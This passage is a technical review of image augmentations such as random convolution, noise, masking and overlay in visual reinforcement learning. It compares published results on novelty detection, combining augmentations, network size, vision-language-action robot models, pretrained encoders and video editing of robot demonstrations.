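An agent choosing actions should ignore irrelevant changes, but the same invariance may erase small differences that a novelty detector has to notice. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Pecháč, 2023), a doctoral thesis on the same methods, lists three requirements for a trained target model: identical states should have identical features, similar states should have similar features, and different states should have features far apart. The difficulty is deciding how large a difference must be for two states to count as different.

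Random convolution blurs the small differences between one moment and the next. A filter whose largest weight is off-centre shifts the picture by about one pixel, so a target model that learns to ignore such filters may also become less sensitive to a character or enemy that has moved by one pixel.

The SND-V loss shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose one in a hundred of the different pairs are near twins, such as two frames in which an enemy has barely moved, and the disturbance makes them indistinguishable from matching pairs. For pairs that all look alike, the loss is lowest when the squared distance between features equals the share of those pairs that are really different. That share is 0.005/0.505, or about 0.01, so the near twins end up with almost identical features. With a milder disturbance that left them distinguishable, the loss would push their squared distance towards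 1. A deeper network would not help with the stronger disturbance, because the information is missing from the images.

Real filters are less destructive than this because they preserve most shapes. The results with tile masking also count against a simple version of the argument. A tile can hide a key completely, making the room look much as it does after the agent has taken the key. But noise with masking did at least about as well as noise alone, so losing some small differences did not noticeably harm exploration.

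Recent theory gives the idea some support. *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies why RND sometimes gives low novelty scores to observations unlike anything in its training data. In its simplest demonstration, the training points lie on a circle, and the empty area in the middle still gets a low score. Burda and colleagues had concluded from the digit experiment that ordinary training does not overgeneralise in this way.

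Jeong and colleagues break the score down into patterns of variation across the data. For each pattern, the contribution is proportional to

(λ / (λ_p + λ))² × target variance,

where λ_p is large for patterns the predictor model learns easily and λ is a constant that limits how closely it fits the data. With λ = 1, an easy pattern with λ_p = 9 keeps 1% of its variance in the score, and a hard one with λ_p = 0.25 keeps 64%. The useful signal therefore comes from patterns that are hard to predict, but only if the target model varies along them. If invariance cut the variance of the hard pattern from 1 to 0.01, its contribution would drop from 0.64 to 0.0064.

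The theory assumes a fixed target and a very wide predictor model, so it does not strictly apply to SND, whose target model keeps changing. But Jeong and colleagues do consider features from pretrained networks useful when they ignore the same things the novelty detector should ignore. By that standard, ignoring brightness is a doubtful choice for a game where brightness can help identify a room.

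Some invariance should still help. *Pitfall* contains blinking and randomly moving creatures, and Pecháč and colleagues think their agents treated this noise as novelty. In the thesis, Pecháč tried to fix this with a version of SND-VIC that also learns to predict the agent's action from two consecutive observations, with the aim of keeping only information about what the agent can influence. It averaged 8.7 points on four Procgen levels, compared with 8.3 for ordinary SND-VIC. The difference is small compared with the spread between runs, which reached 4.5 points on one level.

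**The images may have been too damaged.** In the earlier example with all three disturbances, the filter reduced the contrast so much that noise could make the square's pixel values overlap with the ground's. If the filters follow Lee and colleagues' rule for drawing weights, about half of them would do this to that image. A larger network might recover more from such images, but weaker noise might work just as well and would be easier to try.

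**The size of the bonus may have changed.** Pecháč and colleagues found their agents very sensitive to η, the weight of the intrinsic reward. Training with stronger disturbances could change the scale of the target model's features, and the reward depends on squared distances. If all distances shrank by 30%, the bonus would fall to 49% of its former value, about the same as halving η. Burda and colleagues guard against such shifts by dividing the intrinsic reward by a running estimate of how much its returns vary. Pecháč and colleagues describe only a fixed weight, which they tuned after the augmentation test. The full combination might therefore have needed a different η rather than a deeper network.

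### Follow-up work

Later work has not settled the question. The thesis repeats the comparison of network designs but leaves out SND-V and the augmentation test. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes another method with a learned target, BYOL-Explore, which predicts features of the next observation. Pecháč and colleagues consider it conceptually similar to SND. BYOL-Explore's success supports learning the target but is little evidence about which disturbances to use.

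*PreND* (Davoodabadi, Hashemi Dijujin and Soleymani Baghshah, 2024) is a closer follow-up that cites SND's criticism of RND. Its target and predictor models both process the image with a much deeper, 50-layer network already trained on several Atari games. Each model then adds its own smaller network, which starts from random weights. PreND outscored RND on the two games tested, *Boxing* and *Riverraid*.

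This shows that a deep target model can work, but not that depth was the reason, because the network was also pretrained and each method had only two runs per game. Plain RND also improved when Davoodabadi and colleagues cut the predictor model's learning rate by a factor of 100, which suggests that slower imitation alone helps. They did not compare augmentations, so their results don't show whether a deeper model benefits from all three.

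A proper test could use the recorded-run method of Pecháč and colleagues, which requires training new target and predictor models for each setting but not a new agent. Researchers could train shallow and deep target models with each disturbance alone and in combination, then check whether unseen observations still stand out from familiar ones. Running the test on both greyscale and colour recordings would also show whether the missing colour mattered. Full training runs would still be needed to find out whether a better novelty signal leads the agent to more rooms.

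## When does combining disturbances help elsewhere, and does network size decide?

Combining disturbances helps most when each one prepares the agent for a different change and training applies them one at a time. Adding a second disturbance to an image that already has a good one often lowers the score, although small random shifts are an exception. The evidence doesn't show that larger networks reverse this loss. Larger networks often generalise better, but that would support Pecháč and colleagues' explanation of their novelty-detection result only if larger networks also gained more from the combination itself.

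### Every pair of six augmentations

Laskin and colleagues ran the most systematic test of combining augmentations. On the walking task from the DeepMind Control Suite, they applied every ordered pair of six augmentations in sequence to the same image and recorded the score after 500,000 steps. The table's rows give the first augmentation and its columns the second. Where the two are the same, the agent used that augmentation alone.

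| First, then → | Crop | Greyscale | Rotation | Cutout | Colour jitter | Mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 920 | 849 | 635 | 855 | 797 | 650 |
| Greyscale | 856 | 175 | 349 | 187 | 214 | 231 |
| Rotation | 604 | 403 | 268 | 293 | 392 | 394 |
| Cutout | 722 | 206 | 376 | 215 | 31 | 284 |
| Colour jitter | 831 | 227 | 420 | 407 | 194 | 265 |
| Mirroring | 828 | 210 | 391 | 244 | 264 | 223 |

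Cropping alone beat every pair, and adding another augmentation to it, in either order, lowered the score to 763 on average. But combining the five weaker augmentations usually helped. Of their 20 ordered pairs, 16 scored higher than either member did alone. Rotation accounts for much of this, since the pairs that include it average 377 and the rest 231. None of these 20 pairs came close to cropping alone.

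The order of augmentations mattered less than the table suggests. Mirroring a random crop gives the same range of images as cropping a mirrored picture, yet the two orders scored 650 and 828, so a gap of 178 points can arise by chance. Only one pair differs by much more. Colour jitter followed by cutout scored 407, while the reverse order scored 31, below the 42 points of an agent with no augmentation. That may be a failed run. The table gives one number per cell and no spread, and the conference's meta-reviewer for Laskin and colleagues' paper asked for ten or more runs in some experiments that had used three or four.

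Random cropping combines two disturbances, since it hides the border of the image and shifts the rest. When the researchers tested them separately, shifting clearly helped and hiding did little.

The grid measures how well the agent learns in its original scene and does not test it on new colours or backgrounds. It also leaves out pixel noise and random convolution, and cutout is similar to tile masking but not the same.

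### Overlay and shift in two robot models

In *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, Grooten and Vanschoren trained two vision-language-action models with random overlay, random shift or both on the same image, disturbing only the critic's input. They then tested the models on tasks with altered visuals. The table shows the percentage of these tasks the models completed. The averages cover five kinds of visual change, including sensor noise and camera position.

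| | π0.5, average | π0.5, sensor noise | π0.5, camera | GR00T, average | GR00T, sensor noise | GR00T, camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 73.9 | 40.7 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 50.4 | 39.4 |
| Overlay | 81.7 | 67.8 | 55.1 | 66.0 | 59.3 | 34.0 |
| Shift | 78.9 | 54.4 | 57.7 | 76.0 | 58.4 | 58.8 |
| Both | 75.9 | 49.3 | 48.4 | 69.0 | 55.8 | 42.3 |

Combining overlay and shift did worse than the better single augmentation on both models, by 5.8 and 7.0 points. It still beat no augmentation, by 2.0 and 3.0 points, and on GR00T it beat overlay alone. The most surprising result is for π0.5 under sensor noise, where overlay and shift each helped a lot but helped less together than either did alone.

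Grooten and Vanschoren suggest that the pair disturbs the image too much. Their own test of overlay strength makes this hard to accept. They varied the weight of the unrelated picture on π0.5, without any shift:

| Weight of the unrelated picture | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success, altered tasks | 73.9% | 77.0% | 77.0% | 81.7% | 80.6% | 76.6% |

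At a weight of 0.90, which leaves only a tenth of the original image, the model scored slightly higher than with the pair. The pair used a weight of 0.50 and a shift of at most 10 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. Such a small shift seems unlikely to do as much damage as replacing most of the image.

Chance is at least as likely an explanation. Each setting had only one training run, and testing the same GR00T model twice changed its average by 1.77 points, more than half of the pair's lead over no augmentation. The pair did worse than the best single augmentation on both models, which is some evidence against combining, but two runs are weak support for a general rule.

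### One at a time, or all on the same image?

Combining disturbances can mean stacking them, which applies several to the same image, or alternating them, which applies just one from a set to each image or batch of images.

Stacking disturbances destroys more information than alternating between them. Suppose each disturbance independently leaves the important object recognisable in 80% of images. If training alternates between disturbances, the object stays recognisable in 80% of images, however many disturbances are in the set. With two stacked, this falls to 64%, and with three, to 51%.

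Stacking disturbances also trains the network more strongly to ignore what they scramble. For small additive noise, the penalty derived earlier grows with the total variance. Stacking two independent noises with variances *s*₁² and *s*₂² gives a penalty proportional to *s*₁² + *s*₂², while applying one of them at random to each image gives half that.

The toy agent illustrates the drawback of the weaker pressure. Its shape feature matches the right action in 90% of images. In this example, colour and a new texture feature both match the right action perfectly unless a disturbance replaces them with coin flips.

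| Training | Weight on colour | Weight on texture | Weight on shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scrambled in every image | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| One scrambled in each image, at random | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.59 |

If colour and texture later both point to the wrong action, the second agent still follows shape, but only by 0.59 to 0.53, and a little more noise would make it choose wrongly. Alternating the disturbances is gentler than combining them but less thorough, and an agent trained this way is most likely to fail when several things change at once.

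Pecháč and colleagues' full combination was a mixture of the two schemes, since its images carried one, two or three disturbances.

### Alternating between convolution and overlay

The best evidence for combining disturbances comes from *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026). Its method, T2RD, splits each image's features into task-relevant and task-irrelevant parts and gives only the task-relevant part to the actor and critic. Extra losses train that part to stay the same when the image is disturbed. Each batch for these losses uses either random convolution or random overlay, with equal probability.

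Convolution prepares agents better for new colours, and overlay for video backgrounds. The next table shows T2RD's scores out of 1,000, averaged over three control tasks, with each augmentation and with the alternating scheme.

| T2RD trained with | Hard colours | Easy video | Hard video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random convolution | 925 | 634 | 284 |
| Random overlay | 845 | 860 | 609 |
| One or the other, per batch | 935 | 928 | 818 |

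Alternating between convolution and overlay matched the colour specialist, convolution, on colours and beat the video specialist, overlay, on video, by more than 200 points in the hard version, so the combination was more than a compromise between the two. Adding convolution to overlay helped most on hard video, even though convolution did badly there by itself.

On the task of spinning an object with a finger, T2RD scored 464 on hard video when trained with overlay alone. Using convolution in one batch out of ten raised the score to 703, and an equal split raised it to 833. With 10% overlay and 90% convolution, the score was only 459. One possible reason for the low score with overlay alone is that overlay leaves half of the original colour in every pixel, so the agent can still depend on the robot's colour. Occasional random convolutions would remove that dependence. The experiment doesn't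 test this explanation.

The researchers then applied the same alternating scheme to five other methods, on two tasks with three tests each. Scores rose in 26 of the 30 comparisons, and by an average of 126 points on hard video. The main exception was SGQN, which relies on maps of the most influential pixels and lost 50 points on easy video and 76 on hard video in the finger task. The researchers accept that different augmentations can interfere with one another, and argue that T2RD gains more because it separates the two kinds of features.

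The comparisons with other methods are less reliable than those within T2RD. The "before" scores for SVEA on hard colours and easy video exactly match those published in 2021, so they were probably copied, and differences between the two code bases could account for part of the gain.

### Choosing one instead of mixing

Alternating between augmentations failed when the set was larger and less suitable. Raileanu and colleagues tried several ways of choosing among eight augmentations on the 16 Procgen games, all with DrAC's consistency penalties.

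| How training chose the augmentation | Return on unseen levels (PPO = 100) |
|---|---|
| At random before each update | 103.4 |
| Cropping in every game | 132.7 |
| Best single one for each game | 138.1 |
| Learned during training (UCB-DrAC) | 139.7 |

The averages come from ten runs and have spreads of 7 to 11 points, so the last three rows are hard to tell apart. Random choice is clearly worse and loses nearly all of the benefit of cropping alone.

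UCB-DrAC treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Before update *t*, it picks the augmentation *f* with the largest value of

*Q*(*f*) + *c* √(log *t* / *N*(*f*)).

*Q*(*f*) is the agent's average return after recent updates with that augmentation, *N*(*f*) is the number of times training has used it, and *c* controls how much the method explores. With *c* = 0.1 and *t* = 100, an augmentation used 50 times gets a bonus of 0.03 and one used five times gets 0.10. The method therefore picks the less-used augmentation if its average return is within about 0.07 of the other's. *Q* uses only recent returns because an augmentation that helps early in training may not help later.

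In the examples that Raileanu and colleagues show, the bandit converged on a single augmentation, colour jitter in *Ninja* and cropping in *Dodgeball*. Its success is therefore evidence for choosing the right augmentation rather than mixing several. The bandit also saves work, since finding the best of eight augmentations by trial takes eight separate experiments per game.

T2RD and the random chooser both use one type of augmentation per update, so something else must explain the difference between their results, most likely the quality of the augmentations in each set. T2RD alternates between two augmentations that each help on part of the test. The random chooser used cropping, the best choice in half the games, in only one update in eight. The other updates used augmentations such as mirroring and rotation that may not suit the game.

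*Learning Better with Less* (2023) offers another explanation, arguing that training becomes unstable when the images get harder or their distribution keeps changing. It reports that standard ways of mixing augmentation types, borrowed from other fields, did not make visual reinforcement learning more efficient. Its remedy, CycAug, uses one type per update and switches between types less often.

The first half of that advice fits the evidence on stacking. The second half is less certain, because T2RD draws a new type of disturbance for every batch and still benefits. T2RD keeps these disturbances out of the reward-learning losses, which may make frequent switching safer. But SVEA also gained from the same scheme, even though it trains its critic directly on disturbed images. The CycAug and T2RD papers also measure different things, since CycAug aims to speed up learning and T2RD mainly aims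 to handle new appearances.

### The same stack can help or harm

Stacking does work in one common case, when a small random shift is combined with another augmentation. By default, Hansen and colleagues randomly shift every image by a few pixels, so their "random convolution" is a shift followed by a convolution. Over five control tasks, adding convolution through SVEA raised the average on hard colours from 603 to 895, and adding overlay raised the average on easy video from 578 to 848.

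The same stack did great harm when the algorithm disturbed every input, including those used to compute the critic's targets. On the cube-pushing task described earlier, the agent then barely learned, while SVEA, using the same network, lost almost none of its success in the training scene. Whether the stack helped depended on which inputs it disturbed, and no extra layers were needed to make it useful. *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* also computes the critic's targets without strong augmentation, whatever its type.

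These results seem to conflict with those from the robot models, where overlay with shift did worse than the better of the two alone. The shift may explain the difference. In Q-learning, shifts help stop the critic from memorising its own early errors while it reuses stored experience. Grooten and Vanschoren used PPO and passed over each batch only once, so there was less memorising to prevent. Hansen and colleagues also used a different baseline, shift alone. They did not report overlay or convolution without the shift, so the stack might not have beaten those.

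### Do larger networks gain more?

The claim about shallow networks concerns a difference between two gains. For any augmentation, the relevant quantity is

(large network with it − large network without it) − (small network with it − small network without it).

For the novelty detector, the gain from random convolutions is the score with all three disturbances minus the score with only noise and masking. A larger network that scores ten points higher in both conditions is better, but it gains no more from random convolutions than the smaller network does.

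In *Evaluating generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning with Procedurally Generated Environments*, Freire measured three of the four terms for single augmentations. The standard agent had three convolutional layers and trained with PPO on 200 levels of each of three Procgen games. The table shows the percentage of 500 new levels it solved, averaged over three runs.

| | CoinRun | Jumper | Maze |
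|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 86.9 | 49.7 | 33.3 |
| One extra convolutional layer | 86.4 | 51.5 | 32.7 |
| Two extra convolutional layers | 85.5 | 51.0 | 28.9 |
| Twice as many channels | 87.2 | 52.2 | 31.5 |
| Smaller filters | 88.8 | 56.6 | 51.3 |
| Deep residual network | 93.5 | 56.6 | 51.3 |
| Small network, colour jitter | 86.0 | 54.5 | 34.1 |
| Small network, coloured cutout | 82.0 | 59.7 | 53.8 |
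| Small network, random convolution | 77.4 | 55.5 | 51.2 |

Adding depth alone had almost no effect. The residual network, which has shortcuts between layers and about five times as many convolutional layers, did better in CoinRun. Freire concludes that the bottleneck is in the first layer, whose 8 × 8 filters may compress the image too much, and that a network with smaller filters can match the deep network in Jumper and Maze.

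That last conclusion is doubtful. In both games, the two networks have the same training and test figures after rounding, which suggests a copying mistake. The small-filter network also had half as many channels and extra pooling layers, so filter size may not fully explain its improvement.

The augmentation results are more relevant to the claim about shallow networks. Random convolution raised the small network's success rate from 33% to 51% in Maze and from 50% to 55% in Jumper, but lowered its CoinRun score by almost ten points. A network with three convolutional layers can therefore learn from randomly filtered images, at least in some games and without other disturbances. These results don't show that it could also handle masking and noise.

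Freire never trained the larger networks with augmentation, so the fourth term is missing. Laskin and colleagues provide a rough substitute because they used the deep residual design on Jumper, also with 200 levels on the easy setting. Reaching the goal in Jumper earns 10 points and failing earns none, so an average score of 6.0 means 60% success.

| Change in Jumper success (percentage points) | Small network | Deep network |
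|---|---|---|
| Colour jitter | +5 | −1 |
| Coloured cutout | +10 | −4 |
| Random convolution | +6 | −8 |

Here the small network improved and the deep one got worse, the opposite of what we would expect from the shallow-network claim. But the two results come from different studies. Freire kept the augmentations on during testing and averaged the agent's output over ten random filters, which may have helped the small network.

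The benefit of augmentation could also depend more on how much room a network has to improve than on its depth. Without augmentation, the deep network solved 60% of new levels and the small one solved 50%. When Laskin and colleagues trained the deep network on only 100 levels, it solved 52% without augmentation, and each of the three augmentations raised that by 3 to 9 points.

One of Freire's observations supports the idea that capacity helps a network use variety. Cobbe and colleagues had found that beyond a certain number of levels, adding more improved even the training score of a deep residual network. Freire's small network showed no such effect, and in Maze its training score dropped sharply as the number of levels grew. Freire says the architecture was the only difference. The same may not hold for noise and masks, which remove information, whereas new levels add it.

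### Convolutional networks against vision transformers

Hansen and colleagues measured all four terms, but compared two kinds of network rather than two sizes. They replaced the convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns how they relate, with roughly the same number of parameters. The table shows success in scenes with new colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions, first with random shift alone and then with SVEA and random convolution added.

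| | Reach a mark | Follow a moving mark | Push a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 60% → 89% | 69% → 96% | 26% → 48% |
| Vision transformer | 14% → 71% | 16% → 81% | 5% → 17% |

The transformer gained about twice as much as the convolutional network on the first two tasks and less on the third, but it finished behind on all three. Its larger gains came from a much worse start, because without the extra augmentation it succeeded almost every time in the training scene but rarely anywhere else. On the walking task with hard colours, the transformer finished ahead, rising from 94 to 877 while the convolutional network rose from 520 to 760.

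A network's gain therefore depends partly on how badly it overfits without augmentation, which is a poor guide to whether it can handle difficult images. The experiment can't separate the effect of overfitting from that of network size, because the parameter counts were deliberately matched.

The VLA models are by far the largest networks in these comparisons, with billions of parameters, yet combining the two augmentations still did worse than using the better one alone. This is only weak evidence against size as the deciding factor, because the critic in π0.5 learned from the disturbed images only through a new output head on top of the frozen pretrained layers. A huge network with a small trainable part may respond to combined augmentations more like a small network.

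### When a combination is worth trying

The best-supported combination adds a strong change in appearance to a small random shift and computes the critic's targets without the strong change. Hansen and colleagues found that adding either convolution or overlay gave large gains over shift alone, across five tasks with five runs each. This result applies to Q-learning from stored experience, and there is much less evidence for PPO.

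The evidence for alternating between two augmentations that protect against different changes is good but narrower. T2RD's gains on hard video are too large to be due to chance, but they come from one research group and a few simulated control tasks. Each augmentation should first be shown to help by itself, because when Raileanu and colleagues chose randomly among eight, they lost most of the benefit of cropping. That result comes from 16 games and ten runs, so it is one of the more reliable findings on combinations.

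The evidence for using a strong augmentation by itself is weaker. It comes from a single walking task and from two robot models with one training run per setting.

These experiments don't directly support making the network larger to use more disturbances. A fair test would train small and large versions of the same design with each disturbance alone and with all of them combined. It would also have to train every layer and start the networks from similar scores, so that one didn't have more room to improve.

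## Do simple image disturbances still matter for robots and large pretrained models?

Simple disturbances still matter, but mostly as part of larger methods. In simulation, the best robot models of late 2026 handle new lighting and backgrounds well without these disturbances, though moved cameras remain harder. In two of three tasks on a physical robot, however, a crude mix of static, blur and blacked-out backgrounds did about as well as a far more elaborate method of editing the training videos.

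### Fragile models and a clean second camera

LIBERO-Plus (Fei et al.) tested ten VLA models on simulated tasks, applying one kind of change at a time. The table shows the success rates of four of them.

| | Unaltered | Lighting | Background | Image quality | Camera position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 4.4% | 25.3% | 19.3% | 1.1% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 79.4% | 15.8% |
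| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 76.7% | 59.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 51.4% | 16.8% |

The last two rows show two versions of the same model. A camera on the robot's wrist made no difference with new backgrounds, but it added 25 points when image quality dropped and 43 when the external camera moved. *REKI* (2026), which presents another VLA model, gives a likely reason: these two tests alter only the external camera's image, so the wrist camera still supplies a clean image.

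Fei and colleagues also replaced the external view with black frames, and three models still completed between 43% and 67% of their tasks. When both views were black, success fell to nearly zero. So part of the measured robustness comes from having a second, undisturbed image rather than from invariance. On a physical robot, fog or dim light would usually affect both cameras.

The benchmark's image-quality test is labeled "sensor noise", but *See What Matters* (2026) says it consists of motion blur, Gaussian blur and fog. Training with uniform pixel noise does not directly expose a model to any of these.

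Changes that occur together reduce a model's success more than their separate effects suggest. If new lighting left a model with 90% of its usual success and blur left it with 80%, independent effects would leave it with 72%. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each single change and each pair, and its success under pairs was consistently lower than multiplying the separate effects would predict.

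After further training on more than 20,000 more varied demonstrations, a version of OpenVLA-OFT improved from 67.9% to 79.5% overall and from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera. Its score with changed backgrounds rose by only three points, because it was already 91%. The researchers generated the demonstrations with the same tools as the benchmark, so the result is stronger evidence that training helps with known changes than with unfamiliar ones.

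Newer models leave even less room for improvement on backgrounds. *ΔWAM* reports 94.1% on backgrounds but says that its method does not solve viewpoint changes.

### Reward alone adds little visual robustness

One might expect a model trained by trial and error to depend less on appearances. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, compared PPO with imitation learning on OpenVLA, using a task in which a robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on a plate. Both versions trained with 16 table designs, and the imitation version learned from 16,000 demonstrations. The results come only from simulation and are averaged over three seeds.

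| Test | Imitation | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| New tables | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| Strong texture over objects and arm | 55.7% | 63.0% |
| Strong texture over the whole image | 50.5% | 66.7% |
| New starting pose of the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% |

PPO scored higher in every row, but it also started higher. On new tables, the imitation model kept 92% of its original success and the PPO model kept 90%. With texture over the objects and arm, they kept 71% and 67%, and with texture over the whole image, 65% and 71%. The gap was much larger with a new starting pose, where the imitation model kept 43% and the PPO model kept 85%.

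Liu and colleagues suggest that neither kind of training produces visual robustness beyond the variety in the training images. This fits the invariance argument, because trial and error puts the arm in many positions the agent learns to recover from but never changes how the table looks. Someone has to add that visual variety, for example by giving the critic disturbed images, which helped in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*.

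### What to ignore and what to react to

Noise and random filters can teach a model to ignore a change, but not to respond to one. In *What to Ignore, What to React*, Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained VLA models to do both. During PPO training, their method creates two altered copies of each image. In one, the robot, target object and receptacle stay the same while the background changes and distracting objects disappear. In the other, the target object is moved or turned, so the robot may need a different action.

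The training loss is

*L* = *L*_PPO + α · KL(π(*o*) ‖ π(*o*_same)) − β · min(*c*, KL(π(*o*) ‖ π(*o*_moved))).

The α term penalises different actions when only irrelevant things have changed, much like DrAC's penalty on the actor. The β term rewards different actions when the object has moved, up to a limit *c*. PPO's ratio uses only the original image, which avoids the problem with disturbed actor images.

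Suppose the robot reaches left with probability 0.9 when a cup is on the left. If the cup moves to the right and that probability falls only to 0.8, the KL divergence is 0.04. If it falls to 0.2, the divergence is 1.15, so the β term favours the second response. But the term rewards any difference, even if the robot reaches for empty space, so the model still has to learn the right movement from the task reward.

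In the ManiSkill3 simulator, this raised average success under visual changes by 16.6 points for π0.5 and 9.1 for OpenVLA, compared with plain PPO. The models also improved under new lighting, which the altered copies did not include. Adding the moved-object term also made them more robust to irrelevant changes.

The method needs much more information than a random filter, because it relies on the simulator for exact outlines of the objects and for redrawing the scene with the target in a new place. Peng and colleagues suggest that a segmentation model could supply the outlines for real images, but moving an object convincingly in a recorded image would be harder. They did not test the method on a physical robot.

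### Copying the faults of a real camera

Noise, missing pixels and random convolution can work well together when they imitate a particular sensor. In *Now You See That*, Sun, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to climb stairs, cross gaps and step onto platforms using a depth camera, whose pixels record distance instead of colour. A teacher network first learned by reinforcement learning in simulation, using exact measurements of the ground. A second network learned to copy the teacher's actions from disturbed depth images, with an extra loss that made its features for clean and disturbed images more similar.

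The disturbances are milder than their names suggest:

- **Random convolution** starts from the identity filter and adds a random number between −0.05 and 0.05 to each of its nine weights. The reading for a flat surface typically changes by about 9%. The filters of Lee and colleagues often reverse light and dark, which in a depth image would swap near and far.
- **Noise** grows with distance, as it does in real depth cameras. Its standard deviation is at most about 5 cm at half a metre and 21 cm at two metres.
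- **Missing pixels** come from two sources. About one pixel in 1,000 fails at random. Larger holes appear where the simulated left and right cameras disagree, often at the edges of objects. These holes resemble tile masking, but they appear where a real camera would also lose data.

To test the robot at scale, the researchers trained another network to make simulated depth images look like real ones. They ran 1,024 simulated robots for 100 episodes on each type of terrain and averaged the results over five training seeds.

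| Disturbances in training | Success |
|---|---|
| Weak Gaussian noise and failed pixels | 43.0% |
| Full set | 98.9% |
| Full set without stereo holes | 90.4% |
| Full set without distance-dependent noise | 92.1% |
| Full set without random convolution | 96.9% |

Removing random convolution lowered performance by two points, and removing any single component lowered it by no more than nine, although the full set beat simple noise by 56. The components probably overlap, so several together can make up for a missing one.

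Without further training, the physical robot succeeded in 88 of 90 trials (15 in each of six situations). Both failures happened while it was going down stairs. These trials used only the full system, so the evidence that realistic noise beats simple noise comes from simulation.

The researchers combined all three kinds of disturbance successfully, but they did not vary the network's depth, so the question about shallow networks remains open. Their result does suggest that the strength of a disturbance matters, because each one here leaves the shape of the ground visible, whereas the filters in Pecháč and colleagues' comparison could remove most of an image's contrast.

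### Pretrained encoders

Another approach is to start with an image network that already ignores many changes and keep its weights fixed while the agent learns. Such a network, called a frozen encoder, turns images into features. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, compared this approach with colour jitter in simulated houses where an agent had to find an object such as a bed. They trained each type of agent 25 times, with five seeds in each of five houses. They then changed the appearance of each house but not its floor plan, and tested every agent from the same 25 starting positions.

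| Agent | Training house | Everything looks different |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 93% | 29% |
| PPO with colour jitter | 93% | 34% |
| PPO with frozen MAE | 92% | 26% |
| PPO with frozen I-JEPA | 90% | 39% |
| PPO with frozen DINOv2 | 92% | 66% |
| TD-MPC2 | 99% | 54% |
| TD-MPC2 with frozen DINOv2 | 99% | 80% |

MAE, I-JEPA and DINOv2 are encoders trained on large image collections without labels. TD-MPC2 is an agent that plans with a world model. DINOv2 more than doubled PPO's success in the altered houses, but MAE did no better than an encoder trained from scratch, so pretraining alone doesn't guarantee an improvement.

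Colour jitter gave no reliable gain. It helped halfway through training, but its advantage later shrank. New materials on walls, floors and ceilings lowered success the most, from an average of 94% across all agents to 66%. Jitter prepares agents poorly for this change because it recolours a surface but keeps its pattern. Srivastava and colleagues did not test random convolution, which also changes fine patterns.

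Jitter did seem to help with one change, replacing the goal object with another of the same type. Plain PPO's success fell from 94% to 58% after the replacement, compared with 78% for PPO with jitter. The replacement hardly altered the image's overall colours, while new lighting altered them more and did not hurt PPO. The size of a change in pixels therefore poorly predicts how much it will hurt an agent.

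Simple disturbances may partly explain DINOv2's success. Its pretraining rewards similar features for differently cropped and recoloured copies of the same photograph, while MAE and I-JEPA mainly learn to predict hidden parts of an image. However, the encoders also differ in their training data, and this experiment cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the pretraining method.

*JEPA-Bisim* (2026) also found a large benefit from pretraining, in a planning agent with an extra loss that encourages it to ignore irrelevant detail. With new backgrounds, the agent lost 29.4% of its success on average when its encoder was trained from scratch, and none when it used the pretrained DINOv2 encoder.

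Pretrained features and augmentation can also work together. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) combined a frozen encoder from the same family with demonstrations in which the objects had been moved and rotated. The imitation-trained model scored 0.72 on the simulated LIBERO-PRO benchmark, compared with 0.53 for the best earlier VLA model. This augmentation rearranges the scene instead of recolouring it, which suits a benchmark that moves objects.

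### Consistency in world models

Park and colleagues train VIGOR, the world-model agent described earlier, to make the same predictions from mildly and strongly disturbed images. For a single step, the main loss is

‖*d*(*z*, *a*) − *z*′‖²,

where *z* holds the features of the current image, *a* is the action, *d* predicts the next features and *z*′ holds the actual next features. A second loss pulls the features of mildly and strongly disturbed copies of the same image together.

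The prediction loss matters more on difficult tasks. Without it, the agent kept 89% of its score on the tested DeepMind Control tasks but only 46% on the robot-arm tasks. Without the second loss, it kept 93% on the control tasks and 88% on the arm tasks. Adding both losses to DreamerV3, another world-model agent, raised its average score from 635 to 768 on the control tasks and from 64 to 98 on the arm tasks.

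These are averages over ten seeds, all in simulation. Camera rotation remained difficult, as in LIBERO-Plus, because neither overlay nor random convolution imitates a new viewpoint.

### Editing the training videos

Video editing can add realistic new surroundings to a robot's training data without new demonstrations. *Augmentron* (Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues, 2026) used it to train π0.5 on a physical robot by imitation, without reinforcement learning. The robot had to put a cup on a saucer, fold a towel and insert a flower into a vase. The training set contained 1,793 human demonstrations, about nine hours in total.

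Augmentron edits a demonstration in three steps:

1. Find the pixels that show the robot and the task objects, using the robot's recorded joint positions and a segmentation model.
2. Generate a new room or table surface once, with an image-generating model.
3. Draw that scene from each camera's recorded position and paste the original robot and objects on top.

The new scene therefore stays consistent over time and across cameras, and the recorded actions still apply.

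In the main comparison, the researchers replaced half of the real demonstrations with edited ones and kept the amount of data and training the same. They ran 50 trials per task in each condition, so each figure below is based on 150 trials.

| Training data | Familiar scene | Distracting objects | Steel table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 66.7% | 18.0% | 50.7% |
| Half edited | 76.7% | 45.3% | 67.3% |

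The gain with distracting objects is about five times its standard error, so chance variation between trials cannot explain it. The ten-point gain in the familiar scene is less certain. The researchers trained only one model per task and recipe, so the trials don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

### What cheap disturbances still contribute

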